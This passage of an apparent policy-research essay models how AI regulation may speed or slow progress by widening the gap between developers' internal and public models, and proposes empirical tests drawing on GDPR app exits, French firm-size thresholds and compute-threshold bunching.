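Regulation speeds up progress if $ah$ is greater than $b$ and slows it if $ah$ is less than $b$. A more responsive government (a higher $k$) makes either effect larger but doesn't change its direction.

The table uses $C = 100$, $g = 4$, $k = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

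| Case | Strictness | Gap | Visible capability | True growth per quarter | Visible growth per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| $h = 2$ | 8.3 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| $h = 3$ | 7.7 | 23.1 | 76.9 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

When $h$ is 3, the rules make true capability grow faster but visible capability grow more slowly. An official who compared public models from before and after the rules took effect would conclude that the rules had slowed AI down.

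Showing officials every internal model wouldn't reverse the effect by itself. The officials would respond to all 100 points and set strictness at 10, so growth would be 3.0 points when $h$ is 2 and 5.0 when $h$ is 3. Disclosure would help if it also lowered $h$, as it might for developers that withhold models to avoid attention.

The equations work only over a limited range. If $h$ were zero, they would give growth of −1 point a quarter, which is unrealistic because developers would still know how to build AI models.

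### Which of the numbers have evidence behind them

| Symbol | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | Growth per quarter without rules | Benchmark indexes track actual growth, which already includes any effect of existing rules |
| $k$ | Strictness added per point of visible capability | US policy after Mythos Preview suggests that it is above zero |
| $h$ | Points added to the gap per unit of strictness | A few releases that officials delayed or restricted |
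| $a$ | Growth added per quarter by each point of the gap | Evidence that using AI speeds up research, but little on withholding it |
| $b$ | Growth lost per quarter per unit of strictness | No direct measurement |

Usable numbers exist only for $g$. The least certain is $a$, because even its sign is in doubt. It covers only what a developer's research gains from not selling a model, and lost sales can turn that gain into a loss, as in the example based on Greenblatt's equation. If $a$ is negative, regulation always slows progress in these equations.

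We can compare $ah$ and $b$ even though strictness has no natural unit. Suppose a rule widens the gap by 6 points. If each point of the gap adds 0.2 points of growth a quarter, the wider gap adds 1.2 points a quarter. If the same rule directly slows progress by 1.0 point a quarter, its net effect is to speed progress up by 0.2 points a quarter.

The balance is likely to differ greatly between rules. A limit on training would directly slow research a lot and give developers little reason to hide anything. A review before release can slow research so little that even a small benefit from withholding might outweigh the slowdown. Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to develop its successors would reduce $a$.

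### Strong but late regulation

The equations assume that officials respond at once. Suppose instead that they respond each quarter to what they saw in the previous one. Let $x(t)$ be how far capability is above the path they intended, and let $s$ be the strength of their response:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - s\,x(t-1).$$

Trying a solution of the form $x(t) = \lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + s = 0$, so

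$$\lambda = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4s}}{2}.$$

For $s$ above 0 and up to 1/4, both values of $\lambda$ are real and between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks smoothly toward zero. When $s$ is between 1/4 and 1, the number under the square root is negative, so the deviation oscillates. It still shrinks, because $\lambda$ has size $\sqrt{s}$, which is less than 1. When $s$ is above 1, the oscillations grow. The table starts with a deviation of 10 points that officials notice one quarter late.

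| Strength of response | Quarter 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.2$ | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| $s = 0.6$ | 10 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| $s = 1.2$ | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

In the last row, the problem is over by quarter 2, but officials are still responding to the 10 points they saw in quarter 1, so they take off another 12. When they later see that they have gone too far, they loosen the rules just as late. With no delay, the same response would turn 10 into −2 and then 0.4.

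Late regulators therefore need to respond more gently or find out sooner. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, cite the general limit for avoiding oscillation, which for a delay of $d$ quarters is

$$s \le \frac{d^d}{(d+1)^{d+1}}.$$

The limit falls from 0.25 to 0.057 when the delay is six quarters, which is about as long as the SAFE AI Act would take to come into effect. With that delay, the oscillations grow once $s$ exceeds about 0.24. This applies better to an agency that keeps adjusting its rules than to a statute that Congress passes once.

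Nor does a gentle response help if regulation speeds progress up. Then $s$ is negative, and any deviation keeps growing however promptly officials act.

Real oscillations can't grow forever, since rules can only become so strict. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, shows this for a population whose members may comply or misbehave, and an institution that punishes them based on how much misbehavior it saw some time ago. Once the delay passes a critical length, misbehavior rises and falls in cycles of limited size. The critical delay is shorter when the institution responds more abruptly. In Itkin's example, doubling the abruptness cuts it from 0.47 units of time to about 0.25.

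Itkin, an independent researcher, also simulated 240 agents. When agents reacted only to the latest signal, every run without a delay was stable, but misbehavior passed a set level in 96% of runs once the delay was eight steps or more. When agents learned from past punishment, misbehavior passed that level in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, and when they had fixed habits, it never did. A developer that rushed out risky products whenever enforcement looked weak would resemble the agents that reacted only to the latest signal. The percentages don't carry over to AI regulation, because there are only a few leading developers and they lobby the institution that regulates them.

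### Rules that change the data behind them

Officials may also revise a rule repeatedly, each time using data that the previous version influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this problem for predictive software in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A bank whose software predicts that a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank updates the software, it uses data from borrowers whose behavior the old version affected.

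Let $\theta$ be the settings of a decision rule, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ the loss, or error, on a case $Z$. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

It is performatively stable if, given the data it produces, no other rule would do better:

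$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The search for an optimal rule takes into account that each alternative would change the data. The test for stability holds the data fixed.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers added, shows the difference. A coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But a forecast of 75%, which produces heads 72.5% of the time, has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.2000 instead of 0.2006. The 75% forecast is less accurate about the chance of heads, but it makes heads more likely, and so the coin is easier to predict.

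Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each update multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most they can shift when the settings change by one unit. The size of a shift is the average distance the old data would have to move to match the new. The curvature of the loss, $\gamma$, sets a minimum on how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. The smoothness constant, $\beta$, is the fastest the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change.

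In a simple case of the three equations for regulation, officials set $R$ to match the strictness that the latest evidence seems to justify, $k(C-H)$, and their loss is half the square of any mismatch. Then $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1, and $\varepsilon$ equals $kh$, so strictness settles if $kh$ is less than 1. With $k = 0.1$ and $h = 3$, officials who started at 10 would move to 7, then 7.9, then 7.6, and settle at about 7.7. If $k$ were 0.4, they would start at 40, and developers would hide everything. Officials would then see no danger and repeal the rule, only to reinstate it after the developers' next releases.

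A stable rule can still be a bad one. At a strictness of 7.7, the rule exactly matches the visible evidence, but true capability grows faster than it would with no rule. In this example, officials who wanted to slow progress would do better to repeal the rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where the stable choice is the worst one available.

Officials could easily mistake a stable rule for an optimal one, because they rarely get to try the alternatives. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that you can check whether a rule is stable using the data it already produces, but to show that it is optimal you must know what every alternative would have produced.

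### Where the theory stops fitting

The convergence condition requires small changes in a rule to have small effects. A legal threshold can violate this condition, because developers just above the line have much more reason to react than other developers. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and with repeated updating the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

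Something similar could happen if a review applied to AI models scoring 70 or more on a hacking test. Developers might keep every public model's score at 69. Officials might then see no dangerous models and drop the review, after which stronger models might appear. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the assumption of weak, smooth effects "patently false in practice". They avoid that assumption by choosing at random among several rules, with probabilities that make the mixture stable even when no single rule is. A regulator would struggle to defend a random legal threshold, but it could choose at random which developers to audit.

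Their method also requires putting a series of rules into effect and observing the response to each. Their example is a social media platform that can change its software a few dozen times a year and collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day. Congress might revise a threshold once every several years, and would have only a handful of developers to observe.

The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, that the environment reacts to each rule as if it were the first. Anthropic's response to another export order would surely depend on what happened in June. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) accounts for this kind of history and lets groups adapt at different speeds, which suits AI better. But the mathematics can't supply the missing measurements of how developers respond. For AI regulators, the convergence condition is more useful as a warning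 against large revisions based on a single round of evidence than as a forecast.

### A simulation of pausing AI

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes a larger simulation that WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues built in 2026. System dynamics represents a process as quantities that accumulate, such as capability or public anger, and flows that raise or lower them.

The simulation has three layers. The first, AI development and its markets, affects the second, which covers present and expected future harms. These harms influence the third, where activism, industry lobbying and public concern produce regulation, which limits development. More capable AI speeds up further progress by improving research tools and attracting investment. It also helps safety research, which still has difficulty keeping pace. Activists speed up the regulatory response to harm, and companies with an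 interest in AI obstruct it.

A smaller version contains only a growing capacity and a limiter. WillPetillo and colleagues found that capacity levels off only if the gap between the two adds to the limiter faster than it adds to capacity. One pair of equations that behaves this way is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r(A-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = q(A-L),$$

where $A$ is capacity and $L$ is the limiter. The gap between them changes at the rate $(r-q)(A-L)$. Capacity therefore grows exponentially if $q$ is less than $r$, steadily if they are equal, and toward a ceiling if $q$ is greater. With $A = 100$, $L = 0$ and $r = 0.2$, the ceiling is 300 if $q$ is 0.3 and 500 if $q$ is 0.25.

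WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten the path from harm to regulation and amplify the response, because each step on that path loses time and force. The delay equation supports the first recommendation and limits the second. If a deviation would grow by a fraction $r$ each quarter by itself, the equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = (1+r)\,x(t) - s\,x(t-1),$$

and the deviation dies away only if $s$ is between $r$ and 1. Too weak a response lets growth continue, while too strong a response causes growing oscillations. If the deviation would double every quarter, $r$ is 1 and no strength of response works until officials shorten the delay.

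WillPetillo and colleagues say their simulation's result is somewhat arbitrary because it combines many uncertain and often controversial assumptions. The simulation puts everything on a scale from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that many of its assumptions fail as AI capability approaches 1, meaning full artificial general intelligence. It also replaces rare, dramatic incidents with a smooth incident rate. They haven't yet tested how much the results change when the inputs do. They see the simulation mainly as a way to make people's assumptions explicit.

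They also revised the logic whenever it produced an outcome they found implausible. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes the simulation poor evidence about surprising effects, such as a safety rule speeding up AI. Its core loops don't include regulation widening the internal-public gap, so it can't show whether that effect would outweigh regulation's direct effect.

### Rivals, politics and sudden jumps

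The three equations treat the industry as one developer. Suppose instead that there are two, each with a capability of 100, and officials respond to the average of what they see. One has investors who will fund research without sales, so its $h$ is 3. The other needs customers, so its $h$ is 2. Strictness settles at 8. The first developer then grows by 4.8 points a quarter and the second by 3.2. The average is 4.0, the same as it would be without rules, so a study of the whole industry would find no effect. Yet the best model would improve faster than it would without rules, and the leader would pull ahead by 1.6 points a quarter. This example still leaves out how rivals respond to each other, such as by copying released models or racing to launch first.

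Politics can change $k$ even when AI stays the same. The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws changed after an election, and a developer can spend its revenue on lobbying against the next rule. A government may also abandon its rules. In the equations, growth then returns to its old rate, but *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that ending a partial pause could make progress much faster than it would have been without one. A ban on large training runs, for example, might leave companies free to improve their algorithms and buy more chips. In the example with $h = 2$, two years of regulation leave capability about 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and developers might make up much of that gap within months of repeal.

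Sudden jumps are harder to represent. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how public trust and AI controversies affect each other, and gives a condition under which trust recovers after a shock. But in its baseline version, a shock changes the current level of trust without changing how the system works. A breakthrough in AI could change both. Suppose a new generation of AI models makes internal use more valuable for research, so that each point of the gap adds 0.3 points of growth a quarter instead of 0.2. With $h = 2$, the same rules that had held growth to 3.2 points would raise it to 4.8. If officials responded to the acceleration by tightening those rules, they would speed it up further.

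## Evidence that could test the feedback loop

Most of the effects in the loop remain unmeasured. Economists have estimated similar effects in other industries by comparing companies before and after a law, or companies just below and just above a legal threshold. No formal study appears to have made such comparisons for AI developers' release decisions. The closest studies mostly measure other outcomes, such as share prices or programmers' activity.

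### Why the loop is hard to measure

When two things affect each other, a simple correlation can hide a strong effect. Let $D$ be the number of weeks by which developers delay releases and $R$ the strictness of regulation, both measured from their averages:

$$D = \alpha R + u, \qquad R = -\beta D + v.$$

Strict rules lengthen delays by $\alpha$ weeks per point. Delays leave officials with less to react to, so each week lowers strictness by $\beta$ points. Other reasons for delay, such as failed safety tests, make up $u$, and other reasons for strictness, such as elections, make up $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, a regression of delay on strictness (the straight line that best fits the data) would estimate $\alpha$ as

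$$\frac{\alpha\sigma_v^2-\beta\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_v^2+\beta^2\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of $u$ and $v$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 0.5, $\sigma_u$ is 2 and $\sigma_v$ is 1. The estimate is then exactly zero, although each point of strictness really does delay releases by two weeks.

A researcher can avoid this error by using only changes in strictness whose causes are unrelated to releases. If an election adds one point of political pressure in the example, strictness rises by half a point and delays grow by one week. Dividing the one week by the half point gives the correct answer of two weeks per point. But elections are rare, and they may also affect developers' plans directly, for instance by changing what they expect to pay for chips.

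Developers also act before rules take effect. If a developer moves a launch from June 20 to May 25 to avoid a rule that starts in June, launches will rise in May and fall in June, as if the rule had delayed a launch. Investors seem to anticipate AI releases in a similar way. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds suggestive evidence that US Treasury bond yields move during the seven business days before a model's release and then settle. A comparison that started on the release date would leave out that movement.

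A single incident can affect both regulation and release decisions. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face may lead legislators to draft a bill and developers to postpone a launch in the same week, even if neither group is responding to the other.

Public data also leave out unreleased models, so a researcher might credit a rule with slowing progress that had only moved out of sight.

The small number of developers limits every method. Even if a rule covers two of five developers and those two have the longest delays, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* could draw on more than 50,000 comparisons only because its markets were simulated.

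### What each mechanism should leave behind

A mechanism is testable only if some result would count against it. For each part of the loop, the table gives one observation to expect if that part is real and a result that would make it less likely.

| Mechanism | Signature if regulation matters | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The partner stage changes length when a review rule starts, but only for models the rule covers | Stages change equally for models outside the rule, or end whenever partners finish their repairs |
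| Segmentation | Differences between versions or countries follow legal boundaries and disappear when the law changes | Differences follow risk, cost or language support and persist after the law changes |
| Internal use | The time from first internal use to release grows after release rules tighten, mainly at the developers they cover | The time stays the same, or grows equally at developers the rules don't cover |
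| Concealment | Developers' reported scores fall furthest below independent retests when the reports are just under a legal threshold | Reports and retests differ by similar amounts at every score |
| Developers' influence | Officials adopt provisions that first appeared in a developer's draft, especially ones that burden its rivals | The provisions were already in earlier bills, or officials adopt them as often when developers object |

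Each signature concerns only one link in the loop. To show a complete loop, a researcher would also have to find that the change in developers' behavior altered what officials knew and did.

### Release dates around Executive Order 14409

An event study compares what happened after a dated event with what would probably have happened without it. For the executive order, the obvious dates are May 21, when the White House dropped an earlier draft; June 2, when Trump signed the final version; and August 1, when the framework was due. If the order affected release timing, the time between the end of training and release should have changed only for models with strong hacking abilities.

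The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, so comparing releases over any longer period would mix the effects of the two actions. If the leading developers together release two models a month, ten days would contain fewer than one release on average. A 60-day period would contain four on average, but it would contain two or fewer by chance about 24% of the time. Counting releases is therefore unlikely to reveal an effect unless it is very large.

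Planned launch dates would be more informative. If a developer had recorded in May that it would launch on July 10, and it launched on August 5, a researcher would have a 26-day delay to explain rather than one missing launch in July. The study would also need the dates when training ended and when each outside group got access. It would need announcement dates too, because Qi predicts that developers facing a compulsory wait will announce their models earlier.

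Even training dates are usually missing. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), which studies AI's electricity demand, measures time from release dates because the start of training can't be observed. It assumes that developers train more heavily in the months before a release, and checks whether the places it compares were already diverging before then. This approach is reasonable for studying electricity use, but it can't work when the release date is itself the outcome.

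The main weakness would remain even with good records, because the order's process is voluntary and the developers that take part may be the ones that would have tested longest anyway. Outsiders also don't know which models the government classed as covered, so they would have to guess from public scores on hacking tests.

### What happened to apps in 2018

Studies of this kind can find large effects when there are enough products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The EU passed the GDPR, its data protection law, in April 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. The number of available apps peaked at about 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute to the law the exit of about a third of apps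 and a 47.2% fall in the rate of new apps.

They expected the two changes to happen at different times. A developer deciding whether to build an app considers several years of future revenue, so new apps should become rarer before the law applies. The owner of an existing app can keep earning from it until the law takes effect, so removals should come then. The data showed both patterns. The AI equivalent would be a developer that cancels a future European product as soon as a law looks likely but keeps selling its current one until the law applies.

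Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced new technical requirements for apps, and it then carried out the first large clear-out of outdated apps in its store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

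This objection weakens the claim about removals much more than the claim about new apps. Janßen and colleagues had data on Apple's store too, where the number of new apps per quarter also fell by about half. Google removing apps from its own store can't explain that drop, although some other change in the app business could. Because the GDPR covers any company that processes Europeans' data, wherever it is based, there was no large group of unaffected apps for comparison.

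Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. A survey like this can reveal products that never reached the market, which a count of releases cannot. But a survey of AI developers would have only a handful of respondents, and each would know that its answer could influence the next law.

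### The same model in Europe and elsewhere

Launch dates for one model in several countries are easier to interpret than dates for different models. The model's capabilities, its developer's rivals and the tests completed are the same everywhere, so they can't explain why Europeans wait longer. GovAI collected suitable data on 375 releases, but it used public sources to classify the causes of delays and didn't estimate the effect of a particular law.

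The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, and this change could allow a stronger test. Suppose the average delay between a product's US release and its release elsewhere rose after August from 10 days to 24 in the EU and from 8 days to 12 in the UK. The EU's delay grew by 14 days and the UK's by 4, so the estimated effect of enforcement is 10 days. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if the two delays would have changed by the same amount without enforcement.

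The researcher would need launch dates for each product, country and type of access, because a model may reach European programmers months before it appears in a European phone app. The researcher would also have to include products that never launched in a given country. Otherwise, a law that permanently kept five products out would look harmless.

The main weakness is that the comparison misses any response that affects every country. If a developer spends two extra months preparing a model for European rules and then launches it everywhere on the same day, the measured delay is zero. The comparison would also miss a company that stayed below the EU's computation threshold by training a weaker model for the whole world.

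### French firms with 49 employees

Researchers can detect such avoidance by looking for an unusual number of firms or models just below the threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French labor laws, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. At that size a firm must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and send the government detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts.

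The data covered about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, of which about 200,000 were in manufacturing. Far more manufacturers had 49 employees than 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below 50 employees were also unusually productive for their size, as expected if some would otherwise have grown.

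To turn the pattern into a cost, Garicano and colleagues relied on a common regularity. If one plots the number of firms against their size, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. In France the line breaks near 50 and resumes at a lower level at about 59 employees. If $T$ is the number of larger firms as a fraction of what the original line predicts, then

$$T = \tau^{-(\beta-1)/(1-\theta)}.$$

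Here $\beta$ is the slope of the line, about 1.8, and $\theta$, which they took to be 0.8, determines how quickly extra workers become less productive. Once the laws apply, an employee costs $\tau$ times as much. They estimate $\tau$ at 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor, which implies about 9% fewer large firms than the original line predicts.

It is much more certain that firms respond to the rule than how much it costs. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same data imply a tax of 5.9% instead of 2.3%. Garicano and colleagues put the total cost at 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* fits a different model to the same cluster of firms. It estimates a one-time cost of about a year's salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%, and finds that removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%.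 These measures aren't identical, but the results differ enough that a cluster of AI models below a threshold wouldn't precisely measure what the law costs.

### Counting AI models below a threshold

Researchers can apply the same method to the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations. Suppose a researcher sorts models by training compute into bands, each with an upper limit 25% above its lower limit, and fits a smooth curve to the number of models in bands well away from the threshold. The counts below are invented.

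| Training operations | Models expected from the curve | Models found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 to 0.80 × $10^{25}$ | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 × $10^{25}$ | 8 | 14 | +6 |
| 1.00 to 1.25 × $10^{25}$ | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| 1.25 to 1.56 × $10^{25}$ | 6 | 5 | −1 |

Six more models than the curve predicts lie just below the line, and six fewer lie just above it, so about six developers may have trimmed their training plans. Chance is an unlikely explanation because, if the curve were right, 14 or more of the 16 models in the two bands next to the line would fall below it only about 0.5% of the time.

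There are probably too few real cases for this test. Qi reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted over 30 models from 12 developers above $10^{25}$ operations by mid-2025, and many of those were presumably far above that threshold. If only four models were close to it, all four would fall below it by chance about 8% of the time, so even the most extreme result would be inconclusive. Even fewer developers have revenue close to California's $500 million threshold.

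Poor measurement can also hide a cluster. Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply that errors in French employment figures were typically around 12%. In a simulation with errors of a factor of about 1.65, the cluster at 49 employees became almost impossible to see. Outsiders' estimates of training computation could easily be that far off when a developer publishes neither its model's size nor the amount of training data.

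Researchers could make the opposite mistake if they use developers' own figures. A developer that trained with $1.05\times10^{25}$ operations might report $0.98\times10^{25}$, and enough reports like this would produce a cluster just below the threshold without any change in training. Researchers would need to check some of the figures against computing records. They should also look at models from before legislators chose the threshold, since a cluster that already existed can't be a response to it.

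### From first internal use to release

Researchers could test whether rules lead developers to keep models in-house for longer by tracking the number of months between a model's first use by a developer's staff and its release. They could calculate this from system cards, which developers publish to describe a model's tests and risks, if the cards gave the date of first use. The results would be a firmer basis for policy than the America First Policy Institute's unexplained estimate of two months.

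Recent figures in such a series would be misleadingly low. Suppose two models enter internal use every month, and the developer releases one after two months and the other after eight. By the end of December, the developer has released both models from each month between January and April, after an average of five months. It has released only the quicker model from each month between May and October, so the average for those months is two, and internal use appears to have become much shorter even though the developer's release schedule has not changed.

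Janßen and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they found only 44% of apps in the quarter the apps launched. They solved it by comparing groups over equal periods, for example by counting the apps in each group that were found within two quarters of launch. An AI researcher could likewise calculate the share of models released within three months of first internal use. In the example, that share is 50% for every month from January to September, which correctly shows no change.

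Measuring the gap between a model's first internal use and its public release would require dates for unreleased models, which have no system cards. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as first use. If two engineers try an unfinished version in March and the whole company adopts the final one in June, the choice of date changes the gap by three months. The main weakness is that a longer gap could have many causes, including harder safety problems or a shortage of chips to serve customers. Comparing developers that a release rule covers with those it doesn't would help, but the leading developers all face much the same rules.

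### Retesting what developers report

An independent tester could repeat a developer's tests and compare the results. Because most commercial pressure pushes scores up, the tester should compare the differences on tests that have legal consequences with the differences on tests that don't. If a developer's coding scores are two points higher than the retests, its hacking scores are three points lower, and only hacking scores trigger a review, it is plausible that the developer understated its model's hacking ability.

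Small differences in test scores are hard to detect. On a test with 200 separate tasks, a model that succeeds 70% of the time will typically score about three points above or below its true rate. A developer whose model scores just over a threshold of 70% might gain by understating the score by three points, and a single 200-task retest couldn't distinguish this from chance. The developer's test and the retest would each need about 1,800 tasks to detect a three-point difference with 95% confidence. They would need fewer if both used the same tasks and repeated each one many times.

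To check the developer's report, a tester would need the exact version of the model that the developer tested, the same tools and number of attempts, and a record of any tests the developer stopped early. A retest a year later with better tools might draw stronger performance from the model than anyone could have at the time, and the developer's report would then wrongly look dishonest.

The main weakness of retesting is that developers control access to their models. Developers with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer, so a program that relies on volunteers may find few problems even if concealment is common. A regulator could avoid this by choosing models at random. Even then, a retest can show that a reported result was too low, but not whether the developer knew it was.

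### Whether officials respond to capability

The remaining link runs from capability to government action. A researcher could estimate the policy reaction function with a regression such as

$$\Delta r_t = b_0 + b_1\,\Delta c_{t-1} + b_2\,a_{t-1} + b_3\,h_{t-1} + b_4\,p_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $\Delta r_t$ is the change in the strictness of rules in month $t$, and $\Delta c$ is the change in an index of published capability scores. $a$ is developers' announcements, $h$ is incidents, $p$ is political conditions, and $e$ is everything else. The equation uses monthly changes because capability and regulation have both been rising for years, and any two rising series are correlated.

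A positive $b_1$ would mean that governments tighten rules after capability improves, even in months with similar announcements, incidents and politics. If $b_1$ were close to zero and $b_2$ large, publicity would matter more than measured capability. The announcement of Mythos Preview left open which of the two matters more.

Researchers would have to date each policy action and score its strictness, ideally without knowing what had happened in AI that month. The capability index should contain only benchmark scores that officials could have seen at the time of each action. Otherwise, scores added or corrected later could appear to explain decisions made before those scores were available.

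The main weakness is again the lack of data. There were only 48 months between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 2026, and most of them had no major federal action. Developers also tend to announce a model and publish its scores on the same day, so the regression can't easily separate $b_1$ from $b_2$. Adding the 50 state legislatures would provide many more bills but wouldn't solve this problem, because the same models reach every state at the same time. Differences between states can therefore show the effect of local politics but not of capability.

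### The nearest studies of AI

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the existing study closest to these designs. It measures how programmers responded to US export controls by counting how often they copied, or "forked", code repositories related to language models on GitHub around major US policy events. Average weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around controls that directly restricted advanced chips.

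Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward open AI systems that Chinese programmers can run and modify without depending on American companies. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also moved toward methods that use less computing power. If the controls caused these changes, a policy meant to slow China may have encouraged it to publish and share more.

The evidence for that cause is suggestive at best. China was already promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened, and Chinese companies were releasing better open-weight models during the same years, which would have attracted programmers anyway. Jin and colleagues describe only an association. Forks also measure what programmers do with published code, not what developers decide to release. Jin and colleagues mention that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot moved to more open strategies, but they don't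 test whether the controls led to the change.

Their other results show how much a conclusion can depend on the records a researcher uses. Researchers at US companies openly use Chinese models in published papers, but US patents rarely mention those models. Someone who studied only patents would conclude that US companies hardly use them. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political sensitivity discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents.

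Other event studies of AI examine how investors react. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. From each release to five trading days later, shares that usually move with AI news gained 1.73 percentage points more than shares that don't, or 0.93 points more after adjustment for other known influences on share prices. Twenty-nine releases are enough for that purpose because each one comes with daily prices for many companies, whereas a study of release decisions would get only one observation per release. The paper's calendar of release dates, with a source for each, would still be a useful starting point for such a study.

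### Records that would make the tests possible

Developers already have most of the missing information, though not always in a form outsiders could use. Governments would have to record some of it themselves.

| Record | Who would keep it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release dates, with each change and the reason for it | Developers | Measuring delay against a plan made before the rule |
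| Dates when training ended, staff first used the model, and each outside group got access | Developers | A series of internal-use times and partner stages |
| Launch dates and versions by country and customer group, including cancelled launches | Developers | Comparisons between legal systems |
| Training computation, with the method of calculation | Developers, with checks by regulators | Counts below thresholds |
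| Every test run, including the version, tools, number of attempts and abandoned tests | Developers | Fair retesting |
| Dates when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when it told anyone | Developers and the agencies they notify | Separating late discovery from late disclosure |
| What officials knew on each date, which models they classed as covered, and which drafts they received from companies | Governments | Tracing responses to capability and to lobbying |

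The timing of a record matters as much as its contents, because a developer that explains a delay after a rule has passed can choose the most convenient reason. If it instead files its release plan with a regulator before the rule passes, later changes to the plan are visible. A developer that doesn't trust the regulator with its plan could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. It could disclose the plan after the launch, when rivals would gain little from it.

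The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that California's SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. But the law concentrates on the risks of AI, while most of the records in the table concern how developers respond to rules. A state could learn a great deal about a model's dangers without knowing whether its own law had delayed the model's release.

Governments could also produce better evidence by varying how they apply a rule. Executive Order 14409 allows reviews of up to 30 days, so officials could randomly assign some models a 10-day review and others a 30-day one. If developers with longer reviews shortened their partner stages, the length of the review would be the likely cause, because it was assigned at random. Officials would need to exempt models that clearly required the full review from random assignment, and collecting enough cases might take years.

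In the dispute over apps, the Oxford researchers concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the GDPR from the effect of Google's clear-out without data from Google on which apps it had removed. Research on AI releases could face a similar problem because officials sometimes ask developers to limit access to a model, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless governments record such requests and eventually publish them, researchers may mistake a government's decision for a developer's.
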